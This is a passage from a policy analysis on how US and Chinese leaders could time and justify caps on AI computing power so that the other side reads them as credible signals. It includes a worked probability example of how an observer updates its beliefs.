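A leader can also reduce criticism at home by timing a concession to match the rival's. Trager found that presidents earn higher approval when a foreign state makes a concession than under other outcomes. If China announced a cap on its computing power on the same day as the United States, the president could present the Chinese cap as a victory. But Beijing would learn less about American motives than from a unilateral cap, because a greedy United States might accept the same exchange if it kept its lead. As a compromise, the president could act first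 after Beijing privately indicates that it will follow within weeks. The president would then face criticism only briefly, and Beijing would still see some willingness to take a risk.

A leader can also justify a step as protection for citizens at home. This may be the politically easiest approach in the United States, where many people in both parties think AI is moving too fast. But Beijing might conclude that Washington would have taken the step anyway. Suppose 90 per cent of security-seeking governments would pass a certain AI safety law, and so would 80 per cent of greedy ones. An observer who initially saw a 40 per cent chance that the United States was security-seeking would raise that estimate only to 43 per cent. If the law also covered military projects, and this reduced the share of greedy governments that would pass it to 30 per cent without changing the share of security-seeking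 ones, the estimate would rise to 67 per cent. But including military projects would also bring back much of the domestic opposition that the safety argument was meant to avoid.

A domestic justification may still make a step last longer. Voters who want a safety law for their own protection have a reason to defend it when relations with China get worse, but a new president would probably be quick to reverse a concession made only to please Beijing.
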